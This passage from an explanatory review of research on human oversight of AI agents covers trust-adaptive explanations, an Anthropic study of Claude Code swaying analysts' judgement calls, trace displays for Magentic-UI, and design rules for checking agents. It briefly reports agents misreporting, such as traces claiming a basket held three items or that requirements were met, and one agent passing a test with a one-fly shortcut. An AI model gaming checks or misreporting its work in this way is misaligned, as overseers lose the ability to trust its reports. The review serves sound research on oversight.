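An explanation that makes people more likely to accept an AI's answers could still help those who accept too few of them. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested whether an AI should adapt its explanations to how much the user trusts it at that moment.

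Their participants came from two populations. Laypeople with at least an undergraduate degree answered school science questions, in groups of 30, and medical doctors diagnosed invented patients from their symptoms, in groups of 20. Each person worked through 30 problems in the same way:

1. They chose an answer on their own.
2. They saw the AI's answer and how confident it was.
3. They made a final choice.
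4. They learned the correct answer.
5. They rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

The simulated AI was right 71% of the time, or 64% in a version that overstated its confidence. Srinivasan and Thomason measured reliance only where a person's first choice had differed from the AI's answer. Overreliance was the share of the AI's wrong answers that people then switched to, and underreliance was the share of its right answers that they rejected. This test is stricter than the exam study's because it leaves out people who would have made the AI's mistake without its help.

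Trust strongly influenced these decisions. Doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

In the first experiment on explanations, some participants saw a short argument for the AI's answer only when their trust was 4 or below. Srinivasan and Thomason report that at those times, underreliance was 13% to 31% lower and final decisions were 10% to 19% more accurate than in a group that never saw explanations. Showing the explanations every time didn't bring similar benefits, and it made the doctors' final decisions less accurate.

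In the second experiment, when a participant's trust was above 8, the AI instead gave one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong, such as another illness that could cause the same symptoms. Overreliance fell by 10% to 23% and accuracy improved by 8% to 20%. The warnings also worked less well when participants saw them every time. With the overconfident AI, high-trust participants who always saw warnings did worse than those who never saw them. Combining the two methods, each at its own level of trust, gave the best overall results for both laypeople and doctors.

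Part of the benefit may have come from the time people spent thinking, because the supporting explanations in the first experiment came with a 15-second wait before participants could answer. In a further experiment with laypeople, a forced ten-second pause without any explanation reduced overreliance when trust was high. A message saying that the AI was thinking didn't reduce underreliance, but that delay came before the AI gave its answer, so people had no extra time to consider it.

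The comparisons at low and high trust also have a statistical weakness, because earlier explanations could change people's later trust ratings. The moments of low trust in one group may therefore not match those in another. The gains from warnings were smaller when the researchers counted all the problems on which the person and the AI initially disagreed.

This method would be difficult to build into an agent. The participants learned the right answer after every problem, which let them adjust their trust 30 times in one session. The Leeds traveller never learned that a £41 train existed, so her trust would probably stay high after the mistake. The agent would also need an estimate of its user's trust. Srinivasan and Thomason couldn't estimate trust accurately enough from people's behaviour, and few users would want to fill in a rating after every task. Still, the experiments suggest that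 trust ratings are better used to decide when to give the user a reason for doubt, such as when the rating is very high, than to measure success.

### Decisions with more than one reasonable answer

Every experiment described so far used questions with a correct answer, but people also ask agents for help with choices that depend on judgement, such as whether £21 is a fair price for avoiding a change of trains. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, point out that the usual measures of overreliance don't work for such choices, because nobody can say which answers a person should have rejected. They assigned the agent's opinion at random instead. If people made up their own minds regardless of that opinion, they would agree with it about half of the time.

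The three researchers carried out the study at Anthropic, which published a summary, *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls*, in October 2026. Fifty professional analysts who specialised in causal inference (working out from data whether one thing causes another) used Claude Code to do a realistic statistical analysis. They had to recommend whether an imaginary farming cooperative should expand a programme that gave farms advice.

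The analysts had to decide how to measure productivity, how to compare farms, which farms the estimate should cover, and how to weight the data. Each decision had two defensible options. Productivity, for instance, could mean the harvest per hectare or per unit of cost. Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had to argue for its option honestly, without misrepresenting the data, and to give up its position if the evidence went against it.

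The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. This means that about 86% chose an option when the agent argued for it and about 14% when the agent argued against it, a difference of 72 percentage points. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Ukrainian news report on the study, gives the rate of agreement for each decision:

| Decision | Chose the agent's option |
|---|---|
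| Measure of productivity | 92% |
| Weighting of the data | 90% |
| Method of comparison | 82% |
| Farms covered | 81% |

Some of the analysts stated a preference before the agent gave its view. They changed their choice in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed, according to *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a report by the Romanian news agency Mediafax. These analysts had a preference beforehand, so a lack of one can't explain the difference.

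The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. 54% of the analysts recommended expanding the programme when the agent favoured doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. The main statistical model estimated the effect at 17 points, which chance could plausibly explain (p = 0.069). By that stage the analysts had numerical results and a threshold to compare them with, which were firmer evidence than the agent's arguments. But the earlier decisions had shaped those results. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could correctly predict 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme from the agent's randomly assigned preferences on the four earlier decisions. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

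Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment also left out what had influenced them, but that was the position of a pair of stockings, which is no reason to prefer it, while the agent gave the analysts good arguments. An analyst who found an argument convincing could sincerely give it as her own reason, and TecnoAndroid fairly points out that following a sound argument doesn't mean giving up one's independence. Her manager would still want to know that a different coin flip would probably have produced a different argument and a different choice.

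The 86% isn't a rate for ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences, as the Russian-language news site The Insider reports. Both options were defensible, so analysts made no error by agreeing. They might have resisted a wrong or weakly argued suggestion more. The study also compared agents with opposite preferences rather than agents that did and didn't give reasons, so it can't separate the influence of the explanations from that of the recommendation itself.

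Anthropic was studying its own product, and some of the results favoured it. Mediafax reports that the analysts with the agent took a median of 65 minutes and that three of the 50 made serious errors of method. Eleven other analysts, who had chosen to work without AI, took 90 minutes, and six made serious errors. The researchers warn against comparing the groups because those without the agent had less experience on average.

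The participants were experts, so the results don't apply directly to people who lack knowledge of the task. Non-experts might defer even more because they have fewer arguments of their own, but they might also be warier of a subject they don't understand. The traveller knows better than any agent how much she dislikes changing trains, but if the agent described only the comfort of the direct train, she might well pay the extra £21 and later give comfort as her own reason. Telling her the price and inconvenience of both journeys would leave more of the choice to her, though nobody has tested whether two-sided advice reduces an agent's influence on decisions like this.

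## Displays that help people check an agent's work

Most of the experiments on overreliance asked people to judge one answer and a short text about it. An agent's user has to judge a result and a trace that may have dozens of steps, often while doing something else. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on how to display such a trace. It reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that browses the web, runs code and works with files.

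Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents. But most of them probably knew little about the subjects of the tasks, such as ticket prices at an aquarium.

### A guessed price at the aquarium

Magentic-UI displays its plan, a line of text for each action, summaries of groups of actions, and regular screenshots of the browser. Users can edit the plan or take over the browser, and the agent asks for approval before it does anything irreversible. In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once so the researchers could see how people check an agent while their attention is divided.

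| Task | Wrong final results |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant in the basket | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium | 10 of 12 |

The figures exclude attempts that timed out or hit technical faults. They reflect the agent and the person working together, since participants could step in at any time.

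The family in the aquarium task had two adults and two children, aged five and two, and planned four visits in a year. The saving is

S = 4(2a + y + t) − P

where a, y and t are the day prices for an adult, the five-year-old and the two-year-old, and P is the cost of the passes. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. If it guessed $5 too much for the five-year-old's day ticket, the saving would come out $20 too high, and nothing in the final figure would look odd. Three of the six participants noticed the guess, and none of the three got to the right answer.

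The agent had made other choices too. Aquarium prices changed from day to day, and the three participants who noticed this each wanted a different figure: the average, the highest or the weekend price. The agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, although residents pay a different price. Two participants found this out, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. The researchers accepted such default choices as correct unless a participant had specified something else, so a stricter count might have found more errors.

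Reading a trace carefully doesn't help when the trace is wrong. In the one failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the trace that the basket held three items and believed it, but the basket held two.

Some participants noticed a problem but did nothing about it. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Others looked at the trace only if the final result seemed unlikely. This is a sensible way to save time, but they won't find out that the agent guessed if its guess is plausible. Most found the trace long and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back to after missing a point.

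### Three ways to summarise a trace

For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter displays. The 12 participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, looked at finished tasks and decided whether the agent's answer was correct, or whether they had too little information to tell. Each display opened screenshots with the relevant passages highlighted, and the full trace was always available.

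- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes, joined by arrows in the order in which they happened.
- The cited summary gave the answer in a short text with reasons and a brief account of the process. Names and actions in the text were links to screenshots.
- The list had two parts. Requirements were things that had to be true for the answer to be right, such as a search for a Friday train showing only Friday trains, and each had a tick if the agent had met it. Assumptions were decisions by the agent that affected the answer, such as supposing that a family buying museum memberships didn't want to bring guests.

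| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time | Uses of the full trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds | 4 |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds | 2 |
| List | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds | 8 |

Half of the participants accepted at least one wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the process looked "quite reasonable" and that they could have followed a similar one. But an agent's steps on the web are mostly the ones anybody would take, such as opening the site, finding the prices and adding them up. The agent's mistakes tend to be in how it carries out a step, and a box labelled "find ticket prices" looks the same whether the agent found the price or guessed it.

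Readers can also find an error in an agent's process if they know what the process should include. One participant rejected an answer because the task required the agent to check whether a reviewer had a child, and it never did. To notice this, the participant had to remember the requirements and compare them with the agent's steps. With the list, part of this work was already done. One participant ranked the list first because it showed what the agent seemed unable to find, while the other two displays suggested confidence in the result.

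The list took longest overall because it separated the facts from how the agent had found them. "Context is very torn apart," one participant said, and people went back to the full trace more often to put the pieces in order. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wonder whether this inconvenience helped by making people think harder. When the agent was right, however, people took longer with the cited summary (574 seconds) than with the list (492 seconds). All of these times include thinking aloud and writing down reasons.

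The ranking of the three displays is weak evidence. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Each display also had its own three tasks, so the errors in the list's tasks may have been easier to spot. Even if the tasks were equally difficult, a rough calculation that treats the judgements as independent puts the list's true advantage over the flowchart between −2 and 54 percentage points. The researchers also decided only during the study that "too little information" was an acceptable answer for some tasks.

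On average, participants liked the list best, the cited summary slightly less, and the full trace least. But the full trace came first when the researchers asked which display would best help them check an answer.

### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

In the third study, the display linked the list to the trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the agent's findings contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the text and screenshot behind it. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this display and four with the ordinary Magentic-UI trace. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes for each answer and could search the web.

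| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The rise from 73% to 77% amounts to two more correct judgements out of 48, 37 instead of 35. The paper's averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the gain came from accepting two more of the right answers with the new one. In this sample, the new display didn't reduce overreliance, and participants who missed an error were more confident in their judgement than those who missed one with the ordinary trace.

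The researchers report their results as effect sizes (Hedges' g), which divide the difference between two averages by how widely individual results vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. For accuracy, the effect was 0.18, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so the true effect could be anywhere from a moderate loss to a large gain. For time saved on the errors people caught, the effect was medium, but its interval also includes zero, so the paper's claim that participants found errors faster needs more evidence.

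The effect on confidence in missed errors was 0.85, with an interval from about 0 to 1.9. This is the study's clearest result, although it rests on 11 judgements for each display, some of them from the same people. It is a warning for designers, but the study was too small to show that lists of requirements fail.

The researchers also wrote the requirements, assumptions and highlights by hand, following the agent's own account. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick. These ticks repeated the agent's false claims in a more convincing form, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that they contributed to the confidence. The study did not test software that produces such a list automatically. That software might add mistakes of its own, but it might also do better if it compared each claim with the record, as FaithDetector does for coding reports.

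Participants tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic. Nine of the 12 did this, and they often missed an error elsewhere in the task. In the aquarium example, somebody could confirm every multiplication and still accept the guessed price. One participant accepted the answer because the steps, requirements and assumptions all seemed to make sense. Another complained that they could check individual facts but not whether the agent's search was complete. Two became suspicious when a list contained few or no assumptions. This seems sensible, because an agent that chooses among websites, dates and prices has nearly always assumed something.

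### Steps that readers can check for themselves

A diagram of an agent's steps did badly in the second Magentic-UI study, but a diagram of a calculation did well in another experiment. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 undergraduates at two American universities solutions to grade-school maths problems. All the students had taken at least one maths course beyond high school. Each saw ten solutions in one of four formats, said whether each solution was correct, and pointed out the faulty step if it wasn't.

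The first format was ordinary text. The second showed the text one step at a time, with a summary of the problem beside it and a colour for each quantity. The third turned the solution into lines of simple code, and the fourth turned it into a graph linking the given numbers to the results calculated from them.

| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty steps located | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
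| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text in steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive formats did better than plain text by a statistically significant margin on both measures of accuracy, but not on time. The three didn't differ significantly from one another in accuracy.

Nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90% in the first column, which is higher than the average for any format. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about false alarms. The figures for locating the faulty step are more convincing, because calling every solution wrong doesn't identify the step. The paper also reports the same overall test result for accuracy, location and time, which is probably a copying error, but the separate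 comparisons with plain text support the main finding.

The graph may have helped where the flowchart hadn't because readers could check its steps without looking anything up. One of the problems asks for the area of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long, and a reader can confirm from the page alone that ten tiles make five feet. A flowchart of a web search refers to facts found elsewhere, so its reader can see that the agent looked up a price but not whether it read the right one. The students also knew the subject, knew they were looking for errors, and had to name the faulty step. An agent's users could get some of the same benefit if the display showed the price, the page it came from and the calculation side by side.

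A flowchart may still suit people whose job is to find out which part of a system failed. In *XAGEN*, Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025) built a tool for tasks that several agents share, such as designing a web page. They first interviewed 12 practitioners at their own organisation, of whom ten were developers, managers or researchers and two were subject experts with limited knowledge of AI. Interviewees complained that logs took a long time to learn, that they couldn't interrupt a run, and that they couldn't tell which agent had caused a failure. One said agents would carry on "even though nothing went right".

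XAGEN turns the log into a flowchart of agents, tasks and tools. A language model scores each task's output against the task's goal and gives reasons for the score. Users can add comments, which the model takes into account in later runs. Eight people from the organisation, with varied experience of building AI systems, used XAGEN to repair two sets of agents that the researchers had deliberately misconfigured. They also did a similar repair using raw logs and AgentOps, a commercial monitoring tool for developers.

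Participants rated XAGEN higher for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction, and liked the flowchart best. Several said the scores helped them quickly find the agent at fault. The researchers didn't measure whether people found more faults or found them sooner, but plan to. Some participants copied the model's reasons straight into the agents' new instructions, and one found the model's feedback "sometimes even more thorough than my own". Copying the reasons saves work if the model is right, but a user who can't judge the agents' output probably can't judge a second model's opinion of it either.

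### Editing the plan and thinking first

A designer can also involve the user earlier, instead of improving the record of finished work. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied this with 248 people and six simulated everyday tasks, including booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent first wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out one step at a time. The researchers varied whether people took part in the planning, the execution or both.

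Involvement helped people repair weak plans and correct mistakes during execution, and the tasks then turned out better. It didn't help them judge when to trust the agent. He et al. think this is because a plan can sound convincing and still be wrong. Taking part was also tiring, left people less confident in their decisions, and in some tasks made the plan worse.

A plan for the Leeds booking might read "search for Friday trains, keep those that arrive before noon, choose the cheapest, ask before paying". The traveller would have no reason to change it. The setting that hid the £41 train was a detail of how the agent carried out the first step, and the agent might not have had any information about the setting when it wrote the plan. Editing a plan is more useful for correcting the agent's mistakes about what she wants, such as which Friday she means.

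Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's suggestion, or at least before they accept it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of doing this with 199 people on Mechanical Turk. Participants saw a picture of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave the estimated carbohydrate reduction and similarity in flavour for each.

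One experiment tested three designs meant to stop people from following an AI's suggestions out of habit. One group saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button, a second made their own choice first and could change it after seeing the suggestion, and a third waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear. Taken together, the designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation right away, but didn't eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

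Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people rarely examine each explanation and instead take its presence as a sign that the AI is competent. This would fit the misplaced confidence in the third Magentic-UI study, where people missed just as many errors even though the new display offered more evidence.

Choosing first is hard to combine with delegation, since a traveller who has already found her own train doesn't need an agent. In a lighter version, the agent could ask her one question before showing the ticket, such as what she expects to pay. If she usually pays about £40, the £62 fare would stand out. Nobody has tested this with agents. The question wouldn't help a traveller who doesn't know the usual price, and the extra effort would be worthwhile only when a mistake is expensive.

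### Before, during and after an action

How useful a fact is to someone checking an agent's work can depend on when they learn it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, compares steering an agent before it starts, monitoring it while it works, and auditing it afterwards. Its examples come from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where biologists and computer scientists test agents on ordinary research tasks. The examples show how checks succeed or fail, but not how often. People without these researchers' expertise would probably find each kind of check harder.

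An agent can explain its assumptions before it acts, while they are still easy to change. The laboratory team disagreed about how much of the method to include in its instructions. Short instructions left gaps for the agent to fill, but long ones risked doing the agent's thinking for it. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the short instructions, but the long ones cost more to run.

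A newcomer can't solve this by writing longer instructions, because she doesn't know what to put in them. The agent has to ask about what she left out, such as whether she minds changing trains. Participants in the first Magentic-UI study liked such questions, and two wanted them asked all at once. But five participants added items to their order only after they had seen the menu, so even good questions at the start can't settle everything.

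While the agent works, an explanation can let the user stop a mistake before it spreads, provided the user can recognise the mistake quickly. The laboratory's lead researcher checked for mistakes with a simple plot of the positions of a fruit fly's left and right front legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so the two lines should rise and fall in turn. If the lines don't alternate, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But the plot can look right even when every label is attached to the wrong video frame, which can happen when an agent moves data between Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one.

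Anthropic's data on Claude Code suggest that such monitoring depends a good deal on technical knowledge. Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a layperson could also notice. Anthropic used its own model to sort the reasons.

Users can't watch everything an agent does. A typical stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds, but one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. Among businesses and developers using Anthropic's models through its API, people appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic argues that users don't need to approve every action as long as they can step in when it matters. This is reasonable for a programmer who recognises trouble, but a traveller who is making dinner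 while the agent books the trip needs it to stop by itself before it pays.

When Claude Code stops on its own, it most often does so to offer a choice between approaches (35% of these stops). Only 11% are to get approval for an action, and a request for approval may not show the user any alternative.

After an action, an explanation can show whether the agent used an acceptable method, which the result alone may not reveal. In the laboratory, an agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with a light on and off, then average the results across all the flies. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the whole group. By luck, that fly moved at about the average speed, so the answer was close enough to pass the test. The team discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had done the work, and they recognised it because they knew the correct procedure.

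Such reviews can take a lot of reading. Passi and Singh describe a run of another system, Magentic-One, in which five agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. A review after the agent has acted is still useful for a report or a spreadsheet, which the user can reject, but not for a payment that she can't reverse.

### Design rules and their evidence

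Most of these rules have some experimental support, but no study has tested them together on people who are new to both agents and the task.

| Rule | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Show the assumptions that affect the result. | Six of 12 participants praised them in the second Magentic-UI study, and two used them to find errors. | Tested within a larger display, which didn't help people catch more errors |
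| Show what the agent looked for and didn't find. | Six of the 12 wanted more help with this. | Tested only within the same display |
| Link each claim to the record behind it. | Links to sources made people rely less on a chatbot's wrong answers in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Magentic-UI users found links convenient. | Tested for chatbots, unproven for agents |
| Separate "unknown" from "done". | The third Magentic-UI study used different symbols for them. | Tested only within the larger display |
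| Give a tick only when something besides the agent's word confirms the claim. | Ticks that repeated the agent's claims may have raised confidence in missed errors. | Proposed |
| Break the work into steps that the reader can check on the page. | Zhou and colleagues found that students located more faulty steps this way. | Tested on school maths |
| Ask for the user's own view first when a mistake would be costly. | Buçinca and colleagues found less overreliance, but people disliked it. | Tested on food choices, not on agents |
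| Let users change an assumption and rerun the task from that point. | Magentic-UI participants asked for this. | Proposed |
| Give newcomers alerts and short summaries, and experts the detailed trace. | Passi and Singh recommend it on the basis of their fieldwork. | Proposed |

Like a two-sided explanation, a list of assumptions gives the user reasons for doubt, but it also lets her change any assumption she doubts.

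For the aquarium task, a display that followed the first five rules could look like this. The entries are invented.

| What the answer depends on | Status |
|---|---|
| Day price for an adult | Confirmed on the aquarium's website (link) |
| Day price for a five-year-old | Not found, so the total uses a guess |
| Price of the annual passes | Confirmed on the aquarium's website (link) |
| Where the family lives | Assumed to be outside Washington state |
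| Days of the visits | Assumed to be weekdays, though prices vary |

The second row should also change the answer. If the child's ticket could cost anything from $20 to $30, the saving over four visits is uncertain by $40, so the agent should report it as a range and ask the family to look up the missing price.
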